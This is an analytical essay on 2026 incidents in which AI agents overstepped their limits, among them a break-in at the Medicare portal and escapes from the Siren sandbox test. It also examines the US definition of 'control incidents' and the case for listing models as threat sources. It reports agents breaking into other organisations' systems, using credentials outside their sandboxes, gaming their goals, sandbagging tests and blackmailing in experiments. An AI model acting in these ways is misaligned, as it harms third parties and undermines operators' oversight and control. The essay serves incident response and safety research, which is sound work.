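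OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw it the following afternoon and spent until 15 September confirming that the weakness existed. The email also stated that a model had used the weakness to read files, but the inbox was meant for reporting vulnerabilities, and staff checked the vulnerability first. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

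Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He said that an agent had "infiltrated" a government website and gained "unauthorised access", and that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company took far too long to report the incident. ASD was helping with a forensic investigation into which other government systems the agent had affected. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other systems were potentially compromised.

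Within a day of the news report, ASD described the gym assistant's behaviour as specification gaming. Albanese described the Medicare agent in words that could equally describe a human burglar.

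## The October 2026 US definition of an incident caused by the AI system

Officials had no common name for the summer's incidents until mid-October 2026, when the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined "SI control incident" (control incident for short) in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The term covers an agent's significant actions that break limits the operator had set and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take.

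### The agencies, the new vocabulary and the intended readers

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's replacement for "AI". The State Department ordered staff to use the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

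NIST's AI centre also changed its name. It was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 21 July, when TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported its director's resignation. By 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

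The agencies define an "SI agent" much as CAISI defined an AI agent in January, so the new term would cover an ordinary office assistant that can send email, not only superhuman machines.

CAISSI wrote the document with CISA and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds "especially pre-deployment models and those with reduced safeguards", which describes the models in the summer's hacking tests fairly well. When NSA (2026) announced the document, it urged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices.

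The ten practices are voluntary and cover five stages, from preparation to reporting. The technical ones call for restricting what agents can reach, monitoring them with tools they cannot tamper with, and being able to stop them quickly. The agencies also want companies to hold drills and bring in outside auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to be told about the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

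In earlier slides for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST planned one project on attacks on AI and another on misuse and malfunction. An agent that games its goal doesn't fit well in either, since nobody has attacked or misused it and it may not be malfunctioning. The October definition gives such agents their own category.

### The definition, clause by clause

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to keep people in charge of it. The policies can be "explicit or implicit".

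The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They say severity can depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company, and they leave a common scoring system to future work. Until then, each organisation is supposed to write its own criteria. Incident counts are therefore hard to compare between companies, since two companies running identical agents could report very different numbers.

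An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, whatever the agent's reasons. The definition therefore covers both the erratic agents that worried the Princeton researchers and the patient "synthetic insider" that worried Mallah. An investigator can record an incident without first working out which of them caused it.

An explicit policy might be a written rule or a technical lock. Implicit policies are harder to identify. Suppose a company lets its AI purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per order without a manager's approval. The agent needs a $12,000 machine, so it places three orders for parts at $4,000 each. Every order is within the limit, and the company never wrote a rule against splitting purchases. But the limit existed so that a manager would see large purchases, and the agent has bypassed that check.

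The word "implicit" addresses much of Anthropic's complaint in its reply to CAISI. In the case of the agent without email that sent a message through a calendar invitation, the company now has to decide only whether it withheld email to limit whom the agent could contact, and whether the message was significant. It no longer has to work out which protected property was harmed.

The drawback is that someone has to decide what the operator implicitly required, usually after something has gone wrong and usually on the operator's behalf. A company that doesn't want to report an incident can say it had no such requirement.

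The policies also have to be the operator's own. The access blocks that OpenAI's agent got past on the Medicare statistics portal belonged to the Australian government, so the event qualifies as a control incident only because OpenAI presumably did not intend research on medical spending to include a break-in. Read literally, the definition would not cover an agent whose operator had no objection to such methods, even though the intrusion would be the same for the portal's owner.

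A control incident doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it "may or may not affect an external party". This threshold is much lower than the one for "loss of control", which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If the purchasing agent's manager notices the three orders that afternoon and cancels them, the company has still had a control incident, even though any lapse in control was brief.

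NSA's announcement changes the definition by paraphrasing it loosely. In NSA's version, the agent's actions have "real-world impacts" and are "outside of the user's intent". An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test network might not meet the first condition, though it would clearly be a control incident under the agencies' wording. The second condition is too broad, because an agent that obeys an attacker's planted text is also acting outside its user's intent. A company should work from the definition in the document itself.

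### Why obeying an attacker counts as following instructions

In a footnote to "uninstructed", the agencies explain that actions resulting from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentional backdoor count as instructed, and are therefore "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident. This is an odd use of "instructed", since the operator gave no such instruction and a backdoor is hardly an instruction. The agencies mean that a person chose the behaviour, either by writing text for the agent to find or by training a response into the model.

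The exclusion closely matches CAISI's January category of "uncompromised models," except that a control incident requires damage to the operator's policies or controls rather than to one of the three protected properties.

The footnote also avoids the ambiguity of OWASP's "Rogue Agents" entry, because it limits control incidents to unprompted misbehaviour. The press still uses the older word "rogue", as in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). In the Five Eyes guidance of May, "rogue agents" are always agents that someone has compromised, so a reader who knows the term from that guidance could easily assume that a control incident involves a compromised agent.

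Whether an action counts as instructed can depend on the motives of someone the company may never identify. Suppose a well-meaning volunteer wrote the support page in version (a) of the uptime example, wrongly believing that the latest update is dangerous, and told administrators to disable updates. The agent reads the page and obeys. The volunteer is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the action counts as uninstructed, even though the agent did exactly what somebody told it to do. If an attacker had posted the same words, the action would count as instructed, although the agent's weakness is the same in both cases.

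### Source and target

Another footnote compares control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, which NIST and federal law already define. The agencies write that an AI system "is the source of a control incident", while a system or information "is the target of a cybersecurity incident". A single event can therefore be both. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

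Each term can also apply without the other:

| | Cybersecurity incident | Not a cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Control incident** | An agent breaks into another company's server, and nobody told it to | An agent splits a large order to get round its spending limit |
| **Not a control incident** | An attacker's planted text makes an agent turn off security updates | An agent books the wrong hotel because its operator typed the wrong name |

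The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computing include an agent making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission or moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways. For instance, an agent that schedules warehouse work might run a robotic arm at night to clear a backlog, although the operator allows the arm to move only when staff are there to watch it. No data would leak, no records would change and the computers would keep working, but the arm would be running without the human oversight that the rule requires.

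One of the agencies' examples, an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", belongs less obviously on this list. If an agent exploits a misconfigured server to reach private files, that is also a cybersecurity incident. The agencies may have meant weaknesses in ordinary business procedures, such as an expense system that lets people approve their own claims.

The distinction is useful in practice because the source and the target need different repairs. OpenAI had to contain its agents and find out why they had left the test. Hugging Face had to revoke credentials and check what had been taken, as it would after any break-in. But only the operator is well placed to recognise a control incident. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, and a victim may never be able to tell from its own logs that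 an intruder was an agent acting without instructions.

### Near-misses

A control near-miss is an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, the risk is imminent if the uptime agent tries to turn off updates and a lock on the setting stops it.

"Reasonably foreseeable" also covers weaknesses that no agent has yet exploited. For example, an engineer might find that a supposedly sealed test network has been connected to the internet for a week, and that the agents inside it never used the connection. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a control incident was foreseeable from the moment the connection opened. A company that applied both passages strictly would record many near-misses, which would be a nuisance but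 would also show it where its controls are weak before an agent exploits them.

A near-miss here means nearly losing control, which may be quite different from nearly doing harm. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an open-source maintainer narrowly prevented harm by refusing an agent's malicious code. Under the October definition, this would still be a control incident rather than a near-miss, assuming that AISI's implicit limits on the task ruled out deceiving real people, because the agent had already deceived them by then.

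### The uptime example under the definition

The fourth row of this table is the sequel to version (c), in which the agent gets round a lock on the update setting.

| Version | Who directed the agent's action | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Planted text | The attacker who wrote the page | No |
| (b) Backdoor | The person who built the trigger into the model | No |
| (c) No attacker | Nobody, though the company set the goal | Probably |
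| (c) with a lock that the agent gets round | Nobody | Yes |

Versions (a) and (b) remain cybersecurity incidents, so a company would still respond to them, but with its procedures for attacks.

The clause about purpose is why version (c) is only "probably" a control incident. Security updates are certainly a security measure, and the agent compromised them. But the company installed them to keep intruders out, not to define the agent's task or help people supervise it. Version (c) therefore meets the definition only if the task had an implicit limit, such as "keep the server running without removing its protections". Most administrators would agree that it did, but a company that had never thought about the matter might have to admit that it had set no such limit.

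The lock removes that doubt, because the company has explicitly stated what the agent may not change and the agent has found another way to the same result. NIST's 2012 guide could describe this behaviour only as threat shifting by an adversary. It is the clearest case under the October definition, which does not depend on hostile intent.

### Vague instructions, copied behaviour and partial causes

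On the more sensible reading, an operator directs an action only by asking for it or for something very close to it. "Maximise uptime" gives an agent a reason to turn off updates, but it does not mention them. If setting a goal counted as directing every step that serves it, almost nothing an agent did in pursuit of its task would be uninstructed, and the definition would exclude specification gaming entirely, which the agencies can hardly have intended. "Never let this server restart, whatever happens" comes close to asking for updates to be turned off, so a company that gave that order would be responsible for the missing updates.

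Anthropic's example of the deleted emails is harder to classify. The user wanted the agent to delete only messages that met both conditions, but the user's words arguably directed it to delete every message that met either, and they fit that reading better. The deletion is probably an instructed action under the agencies' definition, and so not a control incident, but it would be one under NSA's paraphrase because the result was outside the user's intent. The agencies ask operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and restrictions. This would prevent some of these disputes, but not those where the person giving an ambiguous instruction believes it is already clear.

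Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another, as some of OpenAI's did by reading other agents' messages. No adversary wrote those messages, so the agents that followed them acted uninstructed. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so OpenAI could treat the whole group's behaviour as a single incident.

Classification is more complicated when the agents have different operators. One of the agents in AISI's tests planted hidden instructions for other people's AI systems to find. If a company's coding assistant had obeyed them, AISI would have had a control incident, but the company's classification would depend on whether an agent can be an "adversarial source". NIST's older definition of an adversary includes only people and groups of people, which suggests that an agent can't be one. But the company's investigators would have to do the same work as after an ordinary prompt injection,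 starting with finding the planted text, so it makes more sense for them to treat the text as adversarial whether a person or an agent wrote it.

Some mixed cases are easy to separate into parts because the definition applies to actions, not whole episodes. For example, planted text might tell the uptime agent to disable updates until Friday, and on Saturday the agent might leave them off because uptime has improved. The attacker directed the agent to keep updates off until Friday, but nobody directed it to leave them off on Saturday.

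In other cases, the attacker's role cannot be separated from the AI system's. An attacker might publish a page that falsely reports a serious fault in the latest update but doesn't tell readers to act on it, and the agent might then turn off updates. The company could measure the page's effect by rerunning the task on a test server, with and without the page. Suppose the agent turns off updates in 90 of 100 runs with the page and 30 of 100 without it. If the page never stops the agent from turning off updates when it otherwise would have, the page caused about 60 of the 90 cases. The attacker is then the more likely cause of any one such case, and the company could reasonably file it as an attack.

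The phrase "primary cause" allows for this, but it makes the remaining third easy to forget. Even after the page is gone, the company's agent will turn off updates in three runs out of ten. The company should record that tendency separately, at least as a near-miss, because a control incident is now more than reasonably foreseeable.

### Telling the government and the people affected

The reporting stage has three practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Notifying government is voluntary, like everything else in the document. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the US rule to make cyber incident reporting mandatory was still waiting for White House review on 10 November. CISA had by then added detail from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' behaviour, to its reporting form.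 The expanded form should work well enough for an agent that breaks into a server, but it is of little use to a company whose agent made unauthorised payments.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, also criticizes the document, arguing that it leaves the people whose systems agents break into "dangerously exposed". But the agencies do address victims. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and under practice 2 the agencies ask companies to set up channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information.

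Those channels help only a victim who has noticed the intrusion and knows which company to contact. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible, and the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. In both cases the victim depended on the developer to work out what had happened and get in touch. Practice 8 is meant for this, but it is voluntary, so a developer can neglect it without breaking a rule.

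Parnes has a point about whom the agencies were writing for, since all ten practices are for the agent's operator and none are for victims. That gap may last for some time. The future work that NIST announced in November includes clarifying responsibilities among "model developers, deployers, and users", and Services Australia was none of these in the Medicare case.

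## Whether a model should be called a threat source

The October definition makes the AI system the source of a control incident, but investigators apply it only after something has gone wrong. A company writes its threat model earlier, while it is still deciding what to guard against. The case for listing the model there, next to attackers and power cuts, has four steps:

1. A threat source is whatever a harmful event starts from.
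2. Some harmful actions by agents start from the model's own tendencies.
3. Those tendencies differ between models in the same setting.
4. A threat model that omits them therefore misjudges the risk.

A tendency here is how often a model acts in a certain way under given conditions.

### Where a harmful action starts

NIST's 2012 guide supports the first step, since it counts storms and worn-out disks as threat sources. Risk assessors trace harm back to the point where they can estimate how likely it is and plan for it. They list a hurricane as a source, for example, without listing the warm sea that fed it. Without this rule, "starts from" can look arbitrary, because every cause has an earlier cause. A model's tendencies come from its training, so one could name the developer as the source instead. But a company that rents a model would stop at the model, which it can test even though it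 cannot see how the developer trained it.

The second step predates the incidents of 2026. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and permission to send emails. In some scenarios, the company was about to replace the model with a newer version. In others, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

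In tests, models from every major developer included sometimes acted against the company they were working for, for example through blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic compared them to insider threats and attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning", in a passage quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

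In the real cases that came to light a year later, by contrast, agents broke into other people's systems to finish tasks that their own operators had set. As far as the published accounts show, none of them blackmailed anyone to avoid replacement. In its September 2026 documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise reported that the unwanted actions it had detected served the user's task and not an independent goal. This doesn't refute the 2025 experiments, since few companies tell an agent that they are about to replace it. But there is now much better evidence for overzealous agents than for disloyal ones, and overzealous agents are enough to support the argument.

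In most of the 2026 incidents, a misleading prompt or unintended access also played a part, so a sceptic could blame those instead of the model. Changing the model while keeping the prompt and access the same would test that explanation.

### Different models in the same weakened sandboxes

Anthropic has done this on a large scale. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives agents routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the agent finish. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all run inside a second, stronger sandbox that protects the outside world. The task may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but it never tells the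 agent to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what is outside. Anthropic ran every model without the safeguards it builds into its products.

Siren counts separately how often a model tries to reach outside, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without a reasonable justification. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These figures were published when Mythos 5.2 was released, two weeks before the full Siren results, and appear to be Siren's count of all outside use, whether justified or not.

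Unjustified use shows the same pattern. 杨 gives 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. If each model went through 1,700 scenarios once, that is about 440 cases for Mythos 5 and at most 27 for any of the newest models. Chance would move the 25.8 per cent figure by only about two percentage points either way. No attacker was present, and the tasks and sandboxes were the same, so the difference has to come from the models.

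The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The clearest improvement is in what they do with the things they find. For a hospital worried about an agent merely seeing patient records, the 21 to 32 per cent figure matters more than that improvement.

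The setting also matters. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 per cent. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three measures, unjustified use by Mythos 5 fell to 0.1 per cent, lower than the rate for any of the newest models without them. So a worse model with good controls can be safer than a better model with none. This supports Hayum and colleagues, who told CAISI that risk is not an inherent property of the model. A useful entry in a threat model would therefore describe a particular model in a particular setup.

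### The same model at two stages of training

Two released models differ in many ways, including capability, so Siren cannot show what caused the difference in their tendencies. Comparing earlier and later versions of one model is cleaner. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

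The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. Normally nobody can tell, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. So they trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news stories and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

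Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In the earlier version, switching the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise (from 24:76 to 40:60). In the later version, the same switch multiplied the odds by about 68 (from 9:91 to 87:13). Greater suggestibility alone does not explain this increase, because the effect changed comparatively little during training in separate tests of coding style, where the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out.

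These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product OpenAI sold. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the trend was stronger on some of those than on others. The experiment still supports the argument, because the model's tendency changed a great deal between the two versions even though nobody attacked it or gave it new permissions. In a second experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's side from 33 to 86 percentage points.

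### What a threat model without this source gets wrong

Suppose a company's agent meets fifty situations a year like those in Siren, with a stalled task, a leaky sandbox and a useful password within reach. If the test's rates held there, which is a big assumption, Mythos 5 would use the password about twenty times a year and Mythos 5.2 once or twice. If the company switched from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, its staff, the agent's permissions and the attackers it faces would all stay the same. A threat model that lists only those things would miss this improvement, and it would also miss a decline if the next version were worse.

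General safety results may not fill the gap either. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to the earlier Opus 4.8's. A customer who read only that result would have had little reason to expect a figure like 39 per cent.

At least one developer already plans for its own models as a source of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a threat model called "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". It covers what the models could do covertly, how much harm to expect from known misalignment, how likely it is that Anthropic has missed something severe, and whether safeguards would stop it. The report covers deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor, under a separate heading. An ordinary company could make a much smaller assessment by adding a row for the model to NIST's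 forms, with columns for capability, tendency and range of effects. "Tendency" would replace the adversary's intent, and the company would fill it in from tests.

### Models and intent

NIST's guide requires intent only of adversaries, so a model can be listed as a threat source of another type even if it has no intentions. People who reserve the word "threat" for someone who means harm may object to listing it, but a lack of intent is only a reason to keep the model out of the adversarial type.

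The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did so after failing elsewhere, which suggests that a model can adapt to safeguards whether or not it has intent. This weakens a better version of the objection, which is that a model without intent may not adapt as an adversary would, so a fixed barrier should be enough.

An assessor can measure this kind of adaptation without settling what causes it. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when it learns something different about its grader, and a company could test its uptime agent similarly. It could lock the update setting on a test server, run the task a hundred times and count the runs in which the agent blocks the updates some other way. If the agent does so in thirty runs, the company needs a second safeguard. It can reach that conclusion without deciding whether the agent acts intentionally,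 a question raised by Anthropic's 2025 description of models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions".

### Defects and unreliability

Calling an agent's tendency to misuse passwords a software defect would not take it off NIST's list of threat sources. NIST's guide already lists software failures, so the tendency would only move to the structural type. Much of the view that such an agent is just faulty software, which the developer should fix, is still right. The fall in unjustified use from 25.8 to 12.7 to about 1 per cent looks a lot like a company fixing a bug.

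A model's tendency to overstep its limits doesn't fit very comfortably among ordinary software bugs. A programmer who repairs an ordinary bug can usually find the line that caused it and check that the fix worked. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully worked out why the newer models improved, though it thinks that training data and practice environments that taught models to respect limits may have helped. The fault is also hard to separate from the product. Customers pay for an agent that finds another way when a file is missing, and the same persistence becomes a security incident when the agent acts outside its sandbox.

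Measures of reliability can miss the problem. The Princeton researchers who replied to CAISI tested, among other things, whether an agent does the same thing every time. An agent that used the outside password on every run would get a perfect score for consistency.

### Tests designed to tempt a model

Siren's scenarios are far more likely to prompt unwanted actions than ordinary use is, and Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world rates. Its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (a completion is one stretch of a model's output). That is far below Siren's 12.7 per cent, but the two figures can't be compared directly, because a Siren scenario can involve many completions and most completions in ordinary use contain no obstacle to get round.

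This objection succeeds against anyone who quotes 39 per cent as the chance that an office agent will misbehave. It doesn't show that the tendency disappears outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour that turned up without a purpose-built trap:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
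- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The effects were minimal, and Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed in the summer. But working around a restriction to reach data is similar in kind to what Siren tests for. A company needs the test to learn what a model does when it meets an obstacle, and its own logs to learn how often that happens.

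The artificial setting may also make models look better than they are, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The 3.1 per cent figure could therefore be too low.

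Awareness is less likely to explain the whole improvement. In the same kind of audit, the figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the rate of unjustified use in Siren was at most 1.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Unless Opus 5.5 could recognise Siren much more easily than the audits, something else must account for most of that gap.

### Who gets the blame

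If official documents call the model a source of harm, companies could cite them to shift blame onto the AI. An operator that gave an agent far too much access could do this, and so could a developer that rushed the agent's training. This is a reasonable worry about press releases and lawsuits.

In risk assessment, though, naming a threat source does not settle who is responsible. A flood is a threat source, but a company that keeps its only server in a riverside basement is still to blame for the damage. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July tests are a more direct example. Everyone involved attributed the actions to the agents, but AISI and Anthropic still had to account for their own parts. AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Anthropic reviewed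 the transcripts for evidence about Mythos 5's alignment.

Leaving the model off the list can shift blame too. If the list includes only attackers and human mistakes, an investigator who finds a badly worded prompt will probably stop there. The operator rewrites the prompt, and nobody asks the developer why the model attacked a stranger's server when another model, given the same prompt, did not. Only the developer can change how the model is trained, and listing the model's tendencies makes it harder for the developer to avoid that question.

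The entry should still record details such as who chose the model, who set its permissions and what they knew from testing. Without those details, the worry about excuses would be justified.

### Acting before anyone knows the cause

The practical objection is the hardest to answer. A security team that sees strange commands on a server has minutes to respond but may need months to learn whether an attacker was involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that the company identified only in August. An earlier search, which Anthropic reported in July, had left out the set of transcripts that contained the incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second look, and found no further case as serious. Few companies could run a search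 that large, and they could not do it during an emergency.

During an incident, then, the distinction is of little use, because the first response is the same whatever the source.

But people write threat models before an incident, when they can plan for several causes without identifying one. Uncertainty about the cause is, if anything, a reason to keep the model on the list. If the list includes only attackers, investigators may keep looking for one long after they have run out of evidence.

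### How far a model resembles a human insider

The comparison with a disloyal employee has lasted since 2025 because it is partly accurate. As Mallah pointed out to CAISI, an agent can have the same legitimate access as an employee. The standard precautions also apply to agents. A bank that requires two people to approve a large transfer can require a person to approve an agent's transfer for the same reason.

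*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* takes the comparison further. Its formal threat model describes only adversaries, but the survey adds an "agentic insider threat" and lists its position as "none". It compares this agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, a description that fits the uptime agent very well. The survey claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because it defines the agent as behaving correctly in every test. Siren found large differences before deployment, so at least some models with unwanted tendencies fall outside that definition, though nobody knows how many fall within it.

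The concept of motive applies poorly to agents. An employer worried about theft by staff might look for debts, grudges or contact with a competitor. An agent has none of these, and in the 2026 incidents the trouble came from the work itself. Siren used urgency, a stalled task and something useful just out of bounds to tempt models. A manager who wants early warning should watch for tasks that the agent cannot finish by permitted means, because nothing about the agent's past will look suspicious.

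Punishment also works differently for an agent. The prospect of losing a job or going to prison may deter an employee from copying the customer list. An agent has no salary to lose, and in the 2025 experiments the prospect of being replaced was one of the triggers for the harmful behaviour. The nearest equivalent to punishment is further training, which requires access to the model's parameters and affects later copies. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may merely teach a reward-seeking model what graders look for in that setting. Plain instructions work better than the comparison with an employee would suggest. In Siren, attempts to leave the sandbox fell substantially when the agent knew the rules, even with no threat attached.

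The largest difference is that a model has no single identity. A company can dismiss a dishonest accountant, but if it runs forty copies of a model, shutting one down leaves thirty-nine with the same tendency. Product names can also mislead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are one underlying model with different safeguards. Pogorelec reports that when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the request is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 if it is about biology. A customer evaluating Fable would therefore want to check all three models.

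This helps the defender, because testing one copy gives information about every other copy in the same setup, whereas interviewing one accountant reveals little about the rest. But the information goes out of date when the developer releases a new version. Between June and November, the rate of unjustified use in Siren changed by a factor of at least sixteen. A company that lists a model as a threat source should record the exact version and setup it tested, and test again whenever either changes.

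## How the choice of sources sets an agency's remit

A company can add the model to its threat model whenever it likes. A security agency has less freedom, because laws and official definitions fix its remit, meaning the harms it may or should deal with. The documents on AI agents draw that line in different places, but most of them come close to one of three rules:

- The attacker rule (A) requires somebody to have attacked a system.
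- The damage rule (B) requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, whatever the source.
- The control rule (C) requires a model to have acted without instructions and against its operator's controls, whatever kind of damage follows.

No agency has published a rule in exactly these words, and several documents combine two of them.

### Which document follows which rule

| Document | Closest rule | What complicates the match |
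|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025 edition and 2026 draft) | A | The attacker's goal need not damage any of the three properties |
| MITRE ATLAS | A | Some entries start with a model's own mistake, but an attacker has to exploit it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A | Its requirements on permissions and logs apply without an attacker |
| NIST's 2012 risk guide | B | Only adversaries can adapt to a safeguard |
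| CAISI's January request | B | Many of its questions suit attacks better |
| OWASP's top ten for agents | A and C | "Agent Goal Hijack" needs an attacker, but "Rogue Agents" does not |
| Five Eyes guidance of May | All three | Most scenarios have an attacker, but most of the text on behaviour does not need one |
| October practices of NIST, NSA and CISA | C | Attacks stay under the older term "cybersecurity incident" |

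The Five Eyes guidance is the hardest to classify. Its recovery advice concerns compromised agents, which suggests the attacker rule. But it also includes the uptime agent, which damages a server's integrity without an attacker and so fits the damage rule instead. The guidance also covers agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. This behavior may not damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it fits only the control rule.

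NIST used all three rules in 2026: the damage rule in January, the control rule in October and the attacker rule in November's draft taxonomy. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because each document had its own purpose. But an official checking whether a particular harm falls within NIST's remit will get a different answer from each.

### Five harms under the three rules

In the table below, only the first harm involves an attacker.

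| Harm | A: attacker | B: damage | C: control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys planted text and sends private data to a thief | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another organisation without instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator had not authorised | No | Usually no | Yes |
| A model hides its abilities from testers | No | No | Probably |
| A chatbot gives a user bad advice, and no system is affected | No | No | No |

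The control rule excludes the data theft, however serious, because the October definition counts an attacker's planted text as an instruction.

The break-in falls within the agency's remit under the damage rule, which is based on what happened to the victim's systems, regardless of who did it. It also qualifies under the control rule as long as the operator had set limits, even implicit ones, that ruled out breaking into strangers' systems.

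The payment usually damages none of the three properties. The agent uses a real account, the bank's computers work properly and the ledger correctly records where the money went. If the agent forged a manager's approval for the payment, that would be a loss of integrity, and the "usually no" would become "yes". The control rule applies even without forgery, because the agent has exceeded its authority to spend.

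A model that deliberately fails a test also leaves the tester's records intact, because the log accurately shows its wrong answers. Stretching "integrity" to cover misleading results would make any false statement by a model a loss of integrity, and bad advice a security matter. The control rule fits this case better, because testing is one of the ways people oversee a model. The answer is only "probably" because a poor score might not be deliberate, and an investigator would have to accept that a deliberately wrong answer is a "significant" action.

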